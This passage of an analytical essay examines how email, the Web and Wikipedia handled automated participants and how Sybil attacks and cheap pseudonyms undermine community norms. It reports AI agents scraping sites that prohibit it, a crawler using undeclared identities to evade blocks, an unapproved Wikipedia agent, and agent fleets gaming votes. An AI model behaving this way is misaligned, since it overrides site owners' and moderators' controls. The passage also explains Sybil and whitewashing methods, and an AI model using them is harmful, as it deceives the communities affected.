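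A fan site that had tightened its controls offers a more direct comparison. Benjamin Mako Hill, who worked on both the NoSleep study and the replication, found that the changes had prevented more than 70% of bad contributions but had also reduced good ones by 20 to 40%. The site's manager was proud of the result, and according to Joseph (2025), in *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*, nobody in the community had noticed the loss. A drop in vandalism is much easier to see than the absence of people who never show up.

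Defending norms can therefore do as much damage as newcomers do, and whether it is worth it depends on the mix of good and bad contributions. If a site receives 1,000 good contributions and 100 bad ones, Hill's percentages mean losing 200 to 400 good ones to stop 70 bad ones, which is clearly not worth it. With 10,000 bad ones, the site would stop 7,000 for the same loss, and most volunteers would gladly accept that. A large enough flood of agents could make it sensible for each community to shut out newcomers, even if the network as a whole became much less open.

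A community that admits people without safeguards also risks being taken over. Joseph recounts how far-right nationalists took over the Croatian Wikipedia's administrative positions and banned people who disagreed, which took the wider Wikipedia community ten years to fix. Making an unfriendly community more welcoming is also slow. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled experiment that gave newcomers on 27 Wikipedias easy tasks and access to a mentor, and found only modest gains.

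### When AI began to contribute

Usenet, Reddit and Wikipedia had to absorb more people, but generative AI can leave a community with fewer people and more text. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites research showing that after the release of ChatGPT, daily visits to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 12% and new questions by more than 10%. More sociable forums on Reddit held up better. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' rules, cites a sharp rise in AI-written posts on Medium, Quora and Reddit over the same period.

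Fewer questions do not mean that norms have eroded, since someone who can ask a chatbot has less need to ask strangers. But when that person turns to a chatbot, the community loses a potential helper, and nobody else can correct or learn from the private answer. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) also describes an opposite effect, in which AI helps novices attempt answers they could not have written alone.

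Open-source software projects, where volunteers called maintainers review code from anyone who offers it, have fared worse. GitHub, in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, notes that AI can produce a contribution in seconds, but reviewing it takes as much work as before. InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* (2026) reports that, in response, the data-transfer project curl stopped offering rewards for reports of security flaws after six years, and the drawing project tldraw began automatically closing all code contributions from outsiders. GitHub concedes that restrictions can fall hardest on well-meaning first-time contributors. Neither article measures how many of them the projects have lost, but Wikipedia's experience suggests that the number could be large and that maintainers would not notice.

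### What human newcomers brought with them

The influxes that earlier online communities survived were made up of a limited number of people. A university admits only so many students each autumn, and many of the users whom Reddit subscribed automatically never commented. The number of agents, however, depends mainly on how much operators will pay to run them. By iLands' own figures, its agent population nearly tripled in about six weeks.

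Human newcomers also had little time to cause trouble, because they had jobs or lectures to attend and had to write each post themselves. Moderators could catch up while the newcomers slept, but a thousand agents can work all night at once.

Many of the newcomers wanted to belong, which made them easier to teach. One NoSleep member described how a moderator's interventions had helped her learn to take part. Members like her can then vote down the next wave's mistakes, so growth can also add people who defend the community's norms. This is the main reason to doubt that growth always outpaces volunteers' attention. The curl project has had a different experience with people who use AI to look for security flaws. Geerling's *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* quotes a complaint that these people argue hard for their own findings but rarely write a fix or stay to improve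 the software.

Agents have an advantage over the students of 1993 because they can read all the rules before they post, which should prevent many innocent mistakes. But following the visible rules may not be enough. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of opioid recovery forums, warns that AI-written support can superficially match a community's norms but still be inappropriate for the person who asked. Agents also may not adapt to a community at all. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes the distinct language of agent communities to which agents gather there.

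Finally, people left when they felt unwelcome. Lin and colleagues suggest a simple model of how departures limit a community's size. If *c* newcomers arrive each month and a fraction *p* of existing members leaves, then

next month's members = (1 − *p*) × this month's members + *c*,

and the community settles at *c*/*p* members. With 1,000 arrivals a month and a tenth of members leaving, it settles at 10,000. If only one in a hundred leaves, the same arrivals eventually produce 100,000.

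A curt rejection makes human newcomers more likely to leave, because they have feelings and other places to go. An agent stays as long as its operator keeps it running with instructions to continue. A community that responds to agents with faster and ruder rejections may therefore lose its human newcomers first and be left with more and more accounts that rejection does not discourage.

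## How email, the Web and Wikipedia handled automated participants

People used automated programs on open systems long before AI agents existed. Spammers used them to send mail, search companies used them to copy web pages, and Wikipedia's editors used them to fix spelling mistakes. All three systems survived, and a stranger can still set up a mail server, publish a website or edit an article. But a few large companies now decide much of what reaches people's inboxes, website owners who don't want their pages copied depend on a request that programs can ignore, and Wikipedia makes bot operators ask permission first.

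### Why spam pays

Email's sending protocol, SMTP, lets any server offer a message to any other and lets the sender enter any "From" address. In 1978 a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation advertised new computers to about 400 people on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. Recipients complained, and the network's managers reprimanded the company, which could work because they knew whom to call.

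Disapproval stopped working on email once anyone could join, because spammers made money from the few recipients who bought something and lost nothing by annoying the rest. To measure how often recipients buy, Kanich and colleagues (*Spamalytics*, 2008) infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and redirected some of its adverts to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases of about $100 each, or one for every 12 million messages. That is less than a thousandth of a cent in sales per message.

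### How mail servers decide what to refuse

Email administrators began by sharing lists of addresses that sent spam. When a machine connects to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up its IP address in a blocklist, such as one of Spamhaus's, and can refuse the message before reading it. Spammers then began sending from hijacked home computers, so the lists grew to cover whole ranges of addresses that no mail server was supposed to use.

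Blocklists don't stop a spammer from pretending to be someone else, so engineers added three checks on the sender's domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail, and the receiving server compares the connecting machine with that list. But SPF checks a return address that readers normally don't see, so a spammer could pass using his own domain and still put a bank's name in the "From" line.

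DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature to a message. The receiving server fetches a public key from the signing domain's records and uses it to confirm that the signature came from that domain and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. Under DMARC, the newest of the three, a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the domain in the "From" line, which is the one the reader sees. The domain's owner can also publish a request that other servers deliver failed messages anyway, put them in the spam folder or reject them.

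A spammer who buys a new domain for a few dollars can pass all three checks, since none of them tests whether anyone wants the mail. The checks are useful because they let receivers track a sender's record by domain. A sender with a bad record can drop the domain and buy another, but large providers distrust new domains, so senders often take weeks to build a good reputation by slowly increasing their volume.

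Filters handle what remains by weighing the sender's record, wording, links and, above all, what other recipients did with similar messages. A single recipient may not recognise a polite letter as bulk mail, but a provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes can see the same campaign arriving in thousands of them. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day.

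Senders never returned to the old norm. The security company Kaspersky classified about 47% of the world's email as spam in 2024, though most people no longer see that spam.

### Who decides what reaches the inbox

A spam filter works better the more mail it processes, which favours large providers. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu and colleagues (2021) traced which companies received mail for a large sample of popular websites' domains. Google handled mail for more than a quarter of the domains and Microsoft for about a tenth, and the leading providers' share had been growing. These figures exclude the providers' own free addresses, such as those ending in gmail.com, so they understate the two companies' share of personal mail.

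Providers of that size can set terms for everyone else. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, include a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing mail, and keep recipients' spam reports below 0.3%. Google counts anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses as a bulk sender. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mail service in May 2025, and Google began rejecting more non-compliant mail that November. The technical standards are open, but the companies chose the thresholds and decided when to enforce them.

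Some people therefore say that email is now open in theory but not in practice. The engineer Carlos Fenollosa stopped running his own mail server in 2022 after 23 years, complaining that large providers discarded his messages whatever he did. His mail was legitimate, but he sent it in small amounts from the kind of address that spammers also use.

The complaint is mostly right about delivery but goes too far. A business that owns its domain can change providers without changing its address, and a small sender can pay an established company to deliver its mail. Nobody outside the large providers has good figures on how much legitimate mail they reject. Email also became concentrated for reasons other than spam. Gmail, for example, attracted many users with free storage and good search. Email is still useful and its standards are still open, but servers are much less equal than they were in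 1990, because a newcomer who wants to run one today must satisfy a few large providers.

Whether the bulk-sender rules apply to AI agents depends on which domains they send from. If iLands' 27,000 agents each wrote to one Gmail user a day from the company's domain, they would exceed Google's threshold more than five times over. They would each stay far below it if they wrote from their own domains, as the agent that contacted Bruce Schneier did. Their emails would also differ from one another, making it harder for a filter to recognise them as a single campaign.

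### The Web's polite request

Website owners have a much weaker tool. Since 1994 they have been able to place a text file called robots.txt on their sites, with instructions for crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically. The file lists the parts of the site that a named crawler, or all crawlers, may or may not fetch. The IETF published the format as a standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. The file can't block a crawler, so the crawler's operator chooses whether to obey it.

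This worked well enough while both sides gained from it. Search companies needed pages to index, and most site owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent. AI companies also need pages, but a chatbot's user may get an answer without visiting the site it came from.

Many owners responded by closing their sites to AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) documented the change by auditing the websites behind widely used training datasets. Restrictions on AI crawlers were almost non-existent in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than 5% of the text in those datasets and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites (*terms.txt*, 2026).

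The rush has since slowed. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) examined the 10,000 most popular websites and could read robots.txt on 6,368 of them. Of these, 16.8% blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, but only 6.7% blocked OpenAI's search crawler. About 11% of the 10,000 sites published llms.txt, a file meant to help language models read the site. Owners seem more willing to admit crawlers that might send them readers than those that only collect text.

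Such counts depend heavily on method. AnswerIndex originally put the figure for GPTBot at 25.2% because it included 715 sites that refused requests for robots.txt. Under RFC 9309, a crawler may treat that refusal as if the site had no restrictions, which is probably the opposite of what the owner intended. In September, Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reported in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that nearly 40% of top sites were closed to AI crawlers.

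### How far crawlers obey

In the most careful experiment, now more than a year old, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) analysed visits to 36 university websites by 130 bots that identified themselves (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*). On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Bots that analyse sites for search marketing complied most, conventional search crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some apparent violations came from impostors using the name of a compliant bot.

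More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell ways to manage bots, and they appear to conflict. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported that the share of AI bots' requests that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, using data from more than 5,000 sites, reported a 98.5% compliance rate among all bots in August 2026. In Europe, according to PPC Land, TollBit found that three AI bots had each accessed forbidden pages on nearly half the sites that named them in robots.txt.

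These results conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Known Agents counts every kind of bot, including the search and marketing crawlers that make up much of its traffic, while TollBit counts only AI bots. The European figure is a share of sites, and a single forbidden request is enough for a site to count. If a random 1% of a bot's requests are forbidden, then after 70 requests to each site it will have made at least one forbidden request on about half of them.

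TollBit's fourfold rise may also reflect a change in what the bots were doing. Some fetch pages for training, while others fetch a page because a user has just asked a chatbot about it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data showing that user-driven crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Suppose training crawlers violate robots.txt 2% of the time and user-driven fetchers 40% of the time. If fetchers grow from 3% of requests to 30%, the overall violation rate rises from about 3% to 13%, even though neither kind of bot violates robots.txt more often than before. Site owners would still be worse off, but the cause would be companies treating a user's request as an exception to the norm, rather than crawlers gradually abandoning it.

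Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to some 50 publishers' properties, and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or roughly 1,000 a day for each property. A crawler needs to read the file only occasionally, so these companies were checking it quite often, but the figures don't show whether they obeyed it.

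### Agents that fetch what they are told to fetch

AI agents are a harder case than crawlers because they act on instructions from many users. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested agents built on six AI models from early 2026. They gave the agents a tool for fetching web pages and told them to scrape the landing pages of popular sites. Of these sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping in robots.txt or their terms of service, and 269 did not.

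When told only to scrape, five of the six agents almost never refrained from scraping a site that prohibited it, while Grok refrained 11% of the time. Claude complied 40% of the time when told to follow the site's rules, and 84% when the prompt also included the full rules. When a strong legal warning was added, Claude and Gemini both complied about 86% of the time, but Alibaba's Qwen complied only 14% of the time.

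When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping and 98.5% of the sites that did not, so it was probably reacting to the wording of the request rather than to each owner's wishes. The other agents mostly followed the instruction.

The test is strict because it counts fetching a single landing page as a violation, which would upset few people. Imperial and colleagues also compared the agents with 180 people and found similar rates of compliance on prohibited sites, and the people were much more likely to hold back where scraping was allowed. The more worrying result is that whether an agent followed a norm depended so much on its user's prompt, since a user who wants the page has little reason to paste in pages of legal terms first.

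The owners' signals are also incomplete. At 1,024 of the 1,626 sites (63%), the prohibition appeared only in the terms of service, so an agent that obeyed robots.txt could still break the rules. About 30% of all the sites used protection services that blocked automated visitors from every page, including the terms, so the researchers had to open those pages by hand.

### From asking to blocking

Some site owners now block AI bots instead of relying on requests to stay away. TollBit reported that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose 336% in a year. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a large network that now blocks agents by default on pages with adverts for sites that newly sign up. But active blocking remains uncommon. In a test by DataDome, which sells bot protection, 65.3% of 21,491 sites let through all ten test bots (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of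 popular websites, DataDome finds*).

A site also has to recognise an automated visitor to block it. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, had used undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that disallowed its crawler. TollBit notes that AI browsers appear in a site's records as ordinary Chrome. A retailer won a preliminary order against a shopping agent whose developer chose not to have it identify itself, but a federal appeals court lifted the order a year after Cloudflare's report. The law may eventually require agents to identify themselves, but site owners cannot count on that yet.

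The IETF has been trying to give owners a clearer vocabulary since early 2025. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), in its August 2026 draft, defines two uses that an owner can allow or disallow, AI training and search. The working group had not agreed on the text, and its harder arguments are about uses that fall between those two, such as a chatbot reading a page to answer a question. Even a finished standard would not force anyone to comply. The draft states that "Preferences are not a security mechanism", and the group's charter, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement and auditing.

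On 30 October, four large companies went ahead without waiting for the group. Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic employee, proposed a single robots.txt entry that a site could use to tell every participating company not to train on it. Anthropic began supporting the entry immediately, OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to support it within months, and Google plans to follow in 2027. Microsoft is also participating. Meta has not committed, although *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome attributed half of AI bot traffic to Meta.

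A single entry would spare site owners from maintaining a list of crawlers. The proposal has no official standing, but Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that adoption by four companies this large may make it the standard in practice. Something similar happened with email, but here the companies setting the terms are the ones whose conduct the norm is supposed to limit. Abu-Fadel quotes a publishing executive who called the entry "window dressing" because the companies had not promised to stop buying material from other scrapers.

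Stronger barriers would also have drawbacks. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access is a central benefit of an open internet because people use it to find, preserve and study what is online. A website owner who blocks every unfamiliar program to stop AI companies will also block archivers and small search engines.

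### Wikipedia's licences for bots

On Wikipedia, by contrast, anyone may edit by hand, but the English edition, according to Malwarebytes, requires formal approval for bots. The operator creates a separate account, usually with "bot" in its name, and files a public request that describes the task, how often the bot will run and how many pages it will change. Other editors can object. The Bot Approvals Group, a small group of experienced volunteers, normally orders a short trial, perhaps of 50 edits, and examines the results before deciding.

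An approved Wikipedia bot gets a flag on its account, which marks its edits and lets people hide them from lists of recent changes. Approval covers only the task described, and a bot doing non-urgent work should make at most about one edit every ten seconds. The operator must answer questions and repair damage. Many bots have a stop button that editors can use, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions.

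Operators accept these rules partly because the licence is useful to them. An unlicensed program that makes thousands of edits would quickly attract attention and be blocked, but when a program has a licence, other volunteers know what it is for and can ignore its routine work.

Generative AI made it possible to produce whole articles as well as routine corrections. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes how, in August 2025, editors allowed administrators to skip the usual week of discussion and delete AI-generated articles that met set criteria. Editors later adopted a guideline against using AI to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, they replaced it with a broader rule against using language models to generate or rewrite article content.

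The new rule has exceptions for translation and for suggested improvements to an editor's own writing, provided a human reviews them and the model adds no content of its own. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that complaints about AI text had been overwhelming the volunteers who handle them. The German-language Wikipedia went further and adopted a comprehensive ban with almost two-thirds of the vote, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

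The best-known case of an agent, an account called TomWikiAssist, came just before the March decision. It had written articles on subjects including Constitutional AI, a method of training AI models. A volunteer, SecretSpectre, noticed what looked like AI writing and asked about it, and the account admitted to being an AI agent. The editor Ilyas Lebleu blocked it because it had no bot approval. The agent then published blog posts complaining about its treatment, and The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that it also filed a conduct complaint against human editors. But Gizmodo reports that on 12 March the agent acknowledged on its blog that the block followed Wikipedia's rules.

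Editors blocked TomWikiAssist under Wikipedia's existing bot rules, which applied whatever the quality of its articles and didn't require anyone to settle whether an AI could be a sincere contributor. Detection was the weak point, because it depended on a volunteer spotting the writing and the agent then answering honestly. ForkLog reports that editors felt lucky in this respect, since other agents' operators have reasons to hide. In Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Lebleu, who also proposed the March guideline, says that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

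### Why the outcomes differed

Email became concentrated because receivers could refuse mail, and those that handled the most mail were best at deciding what to refuse. Website owners can refuse visitors too, but they want strangers to read their pages, and a program that looks like Chrome is hard to tell from a reader. For most of the Web's history they relied on goodwill, which weakened as crawling brought them fewer visitors in return. It is fair to say that norms on the Web have eroded, but it is unclear how much because consistent measurements are lacking. Wikipedia could license bots because one community controls the whole site and can block a bot everywhere on it.

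Agents on social networks share some of the features that led to each outcome. A company that runs thousands of agents under its own name resembles a bulk mailer, and other servers can hold it to account in much the same way. An agent that uses its owner's browser resembles the Web's undeclared visitors. Licensing like Wikipedia's is possible when an agent's operator is known and its task is narrow enough to describe, but operators have less reason to apply on a social network. Mastodon, for example, lets people mark an account as automated, but an unmarked agent can post just as freely.

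Email's history is some evidence against the argument that norms on open networks must erode. Email stayed usable despite more spam than volunteers could have read, because companies paid for automated filters. Google could pay for Gmail's filters out of a very large business. A Mastodon server with a few thousand members and a handful of volunteer moderators cannot, so it would have to use someone else's filters and accept some of their judgements about what to block.

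Wikipedia's approach would burden such a server much less, but only for agents whose tasks are known in advance. The server's moderators could easily approve a bot that adds missing picture descriptions, has a named operator and stops when they ask. An iLands agent looking for ways to pay for its own computing would struggle to fill in the form, because neither the agent nor its operator can predict what it will do.

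## Cheap identities, false crowds and reputation

Wikipedia's editors could stop TomWikiAssist because it used one account and admitted to being an agent. An operator who expected a block could have run a hundred accounts at once, or opened a new one after each block. Economists and computer scientists have studied both tactics for more than twenty years. They have found that a community that trusts every new account is vulnerable to both. A community can still keep order when anyone can open new accounts at will, provided it treats newcomers badly enough, even though most of them will have done nothing wrong.

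### Crowds, fresh starts and floods

In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many identities that others take for separate participants. A restaurant owner who reviews her own restaurant using fifty names is carrying out a small one. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one, which requires only one identity at a time. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retell a press report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved on to others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse that also banished her, and she was last heard claiming to be dying of AIDS.

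Honest agents can also do harm by being numerous, as the forty emails to Jeff Sebo may show. If each came from a different agent in good standing, even a perfect register of identities would not have stopped any of them. To prevent this, either the recipient's mail provider or the company that runs the agents has to limit the total number of emails.

Moltbook, the social site for AI agents, was vulnerable to all of these problems. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a security company's account of the site's exposed database, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could have registered millions more agents with a simple loop, because the site did not limit the rate of registration. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz describing the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots."

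Moltbook allowed one person to own 88 agents, so owning them becomes a Sybil attack only when other participants mistake the agents' votes or replies for independent opinions. A post with 88 upvotes might have had the support of 88 owners or of one.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts, apparently working in coordination, had written 32% of about 406,000 comments on the site. A daily comment limit per account would have stopped those four, but whoever ran them could have spread the same comments over thousands of accounts.

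Another forum for agents, 1F916, does have daily limits. Each agent receives a secret key when it registers, and the key allows one post, 20 comments and 50 votes a day. The forum asks for no email address or human owner, and "Whoever holds the key IS the citizen." The writer Howard Rheingold (2026) shared the forum's front page on Mastodon and quoted its admission that nothing stops humans from posting by hand.

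*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) points out that limits per identity work only if identities cost something. The forum bans voting for oneself, but its published constitution does not limit how many keys one operator may hold. An operator with 100 keys gets 100 posts and 5,000 votes a day, and can use 99 of the keys to vote for the hundredth.

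### Why a network cannot count strangers

It would help if a server could tell whether two unfamiliar accounts belonged to different parties. Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which introduced the term, proved that this is practically impossible in a large network without a trusted authority.

In his model, participants know one another only through messages. The model favors the defenders because every message arrives and attackers cannot break the encryption or jam the network. Without an authority to vouch for them, two accounts can prove directly that they belong to different parties only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

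Suppose a server requires each account to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary phone one minute. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and pass for 1,000 participants. Making the puzzles harder would shut out the phones long before it stopped the attacker. The server also has to test all accounts at once. If it tests them as they arrive, even a phone can open 1,440 accounts in a day by solving one puzzle after another.

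The server could instead accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. But an attacker who controls that many accepted accounts can use them to vouch for any number of fakes. Even an attacker with a single phone can get fakes accepted if members run their tests at different times, by presenting a different identity to each group of members. If there are 1,000 honest members and each identity needs five vouchers, such an attacker can get 200 identities accepted.

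Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under three conditions he considered unrealistic: all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and accepting an identity requires more vouchers than there are attackers.

This result matters where a community counts each account as a separate person, as in votes, ratings, follower numbers and reports of abuse. Many norms do not depend on a count. Moderators can delete an insult, for example, without knowing how many people run the accounts in the discussion.

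Douceur also noted that a system can rely on an authority without appearing to. Some systems that seemed to have none identified computers by their IP addresses, and so relied on the organisations that assign those addresses. Email blocklists do the same, which is partly why they work better than anything similar could on Nostr, where users generate their own keys.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Whitewashing raises a different problem, because the community may know perfectly well that a name has a bad record and still be unable to do anything to the person behind it. Friedman and Resnick studied this with a model of a large group whose members meet in random pairs. At each meeting, both members choose whether to cooperate or cheat, with these payoffs:

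| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Cheat | 2 | 0 |

At the end of each period, a fraction *α* of the members leaves and the same number of newcomers joins. Everyone can see the full record attached to every name. But members can take a new name at any time, free of charge, and nobody can then tell them apart from real newcomers.

If names were permanent, it would be enough for members to cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous period. A cheat would gain one point but be punished at the next meeting. The rule fails when members can change names freely, because a cheat can return each time as a trusted stranger and earn 2 points in every period instead of 1.

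In principle, a group can make changing names useless to a cheat if everybody stops cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats. But people also make mistakes. Friedman and Resnick mention a backgammon player who loses the connection while behind and seems to have quit on purpose. In a group of 10,000 where one action in 1,000 goes wrong, about ten mistakes happen in every period, so cooperation would end almost at once, and a single malicious member could also end it for fun.

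The group can do much better by treating newcomers worse than established members at first. A newcomer must cooperate for one period with established members, who cheat the newcomer part of the time. Those who put up with this count as established from then on. Nobody wants to cheat and change names, because they would have to start again as a newcomer.

Suppose a tenth of the members leave each period, the group is very large and mistakes are very rare. Friedman and Resnick's formula then implies that established members should cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. Newcomers average −0.05 points in their first period, while established members average 1.06. A member who cheats gains one point now but has a 0.9 probability of still being in the group next period, when being a newcomer again lowers their score by 1.11 points. The expected loss is therefore also one point, so cheating brings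 no net gain.

The whole group averages 0.947 points per period, compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. In general, the average is

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*).

Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better when the group is large and mistakes happen. Their proof shows that in any stable arrangement, established members must on average do enough better than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and returning under a new name. The way to create that gap with the fewest points lost overall is for established members to cheat newcomers. Each time this happens, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of 2, because the newcomer loses 2 and the established member gains 1, so a small loss creates a large gap. When newcomers start out by treating one another badly, nobody gains, so more points are lost to create the same gap.

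Newcomers to a large group would nearly always owe dues even if the group charged them only after a period in which somebody cheated. Somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, and the group cannot tell a mistake from deliberate cheating.

These results support the premise that penalties work only if a punished member loses something by returning under a new identity. They also count against the conclusion that norms must therefore erode, because the protocol does not have to impose that loss. A Nostr key can stay free as long as a new key earns little trust. In the model, a member who stays for ten periods loses only about half a point out of ten under this arrangement. The loss grows with turnover, reaching about 14% if a quarter of the members leave each period.

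Some real communities already impose dues of this kind on newcomers. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who sent goods to established buyers immediately but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear first. In online swaps of Magic cards, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

Distrust can do more harm in a support group than in a card market. In another case they retell, a girl who said she was 15 deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Many parents stopped posting after the deception came out. Those who remained agreed to let a coordinator verify that members had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers, who presumably needed support as much as the existing members did.

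Feldman and Chuang reached a similar result in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a different model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Some players helped anyone with a good record and helped strangers only some of the time. If they helped strangers at least half the time, "whitewashers", who cheated and constantly changed names, always won. Helping strangers less often gave the cooperative players a chance of winning, but left them worse off once the whitewashers had gone.

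### How high the dues must be

Dues are low in Friedman and Resnick's model partly because everyone sees every act of cheating. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what happens when moderators miss some of the cheating.

Suppose a violation earns the violator *g*. Moderators catch it with probability *p* and close the account, and the violator then needs a new identity. This costs *c* to obtain, plus *d* in dues before the identity is useful again. The violation does not pay if

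*p*(*c* + *d*) ≥ *g*.

If a round of spam earns $2 and moderators catch half of all rounds, a new identity has to cost $4 in total to deter spammers. If they catch one round in ten, it has to cost $20. Honest newcomers have to pay this too. If ten of 1,000 newcomers are spammers, the 990 honest ones would pay $3,960 between them in the first case and $19,800 in the second.

Under the inequality, a community can respond to agents in two ways. It can notice more violations, which raises *p*, or it can make identities more expensive, for example by charging a fee or requiring a personhood credential, a token showing that its holder is a distinct human. Agents weaken both responses, because their polite, varied messages are harder to recognise as violations and their operators may be able to pay the dues for much less than a person can.

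### Accounts that wait in parallel

Newcomers' dues are often a waiting period. For instance, a forum might not let new accounts post links for 30 days. Someone with one new account waits a month. An operator who registers 100 accounts every day also waits a month, but then gains 100 accounts a day that can post links, for as long as the registrations continue.

The accounts all age at the same time, so the operator bears the delay only once. Suppose a month's delay costs the operator $100 in lost business and 1,000 accounts mature in that month. That is ten cents per account. If each violation earns $2 and moderators catch one in ten, an account would have to cost $20 to make violations unprofitable. An honest newcomer with a question to ask this week would probably pay more than ten cents to skip the wait, so the rule probably costs her more per account than it costs the spammer. Waiting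 periods still deter impulsive people and give moderators time to prepare for a sudden flood of accounts, but they do little against an operator who plans ahead.

Limits based on how fast humans work have the same weakness. Prost suggests distrusting any assessment of a 7,000-word scientific paper that arrives five minutes after the reviewer opened it, because people read about 238 words a minute and would need about half an hour. But an agent can wait half an hour before submitting its assessment, and a thousand agents can do so at the same time.

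A forum could instead require useful work, such as fifty good answers, before an account gets full rights. This fits Friedman and Resnick's proof better than waiting does, because established members benefit from the work. But a language model can write fifty plausible answers for very little money, and someone then has to check whether they are good.

Good conduct in one activity may also be poor evidence of conduct in another. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied systems that assign tasks to AI agents according to their records on each skill. When an agent has little record on a skill, these systems can borrow evidence from related skills. In one test, an attacker with a perfect record on an easy skill and none on the one that mattered won the assignments after a single fabricated result. The chosen agents' competence was then 0.94 below the best available,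 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusing to borrow evidence for agents with no direct record limited the attack but did not eliminate it. Likewise, an agent that has answered questions helpfully for months has not shown how it will behave once its operator wants it to sell something.

### Free names that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick propose a remedy that would let honest newcomers skip the dues. A trusted intermediary gives each person only one free identifier per community. The identifier is a pseudonym, so other members do not learn who holds it. Members trust newcomers who have one and treat everyone else with suspicion, so nobody will cooperate with a cheater who returns without one. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation.

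The intermediary can certify a pseudonym without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, with an envelope and carbon paper. A woman types her chosen pseudonym on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. She signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter. She can then show the letter to the community as proof that her pseudonym is valid. Cryptography does the same with numbers. The intermediary might still guess her pseudonym from which new name appears right after her application, so she should wait a random time before using it.

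This brings back the authority that a network needs according to Douceur's result. Someone has to check that the same person does not apply twice, and Friedman and Resnick simply assume that each applicant already has a key tied to their true identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no way of ensuring this either, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check. The authority also has to deal with lost and stolen identities. And a name that nobody can replace makes a wrongful ban much more serious, because the victim can't start again under a new one.

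For agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, because one operator can create any number of agents. The community could then judge all of an operator's agents by a single record. This would not stop a flood of agents from thousands of operators running one each.

### Reputation seen from one place

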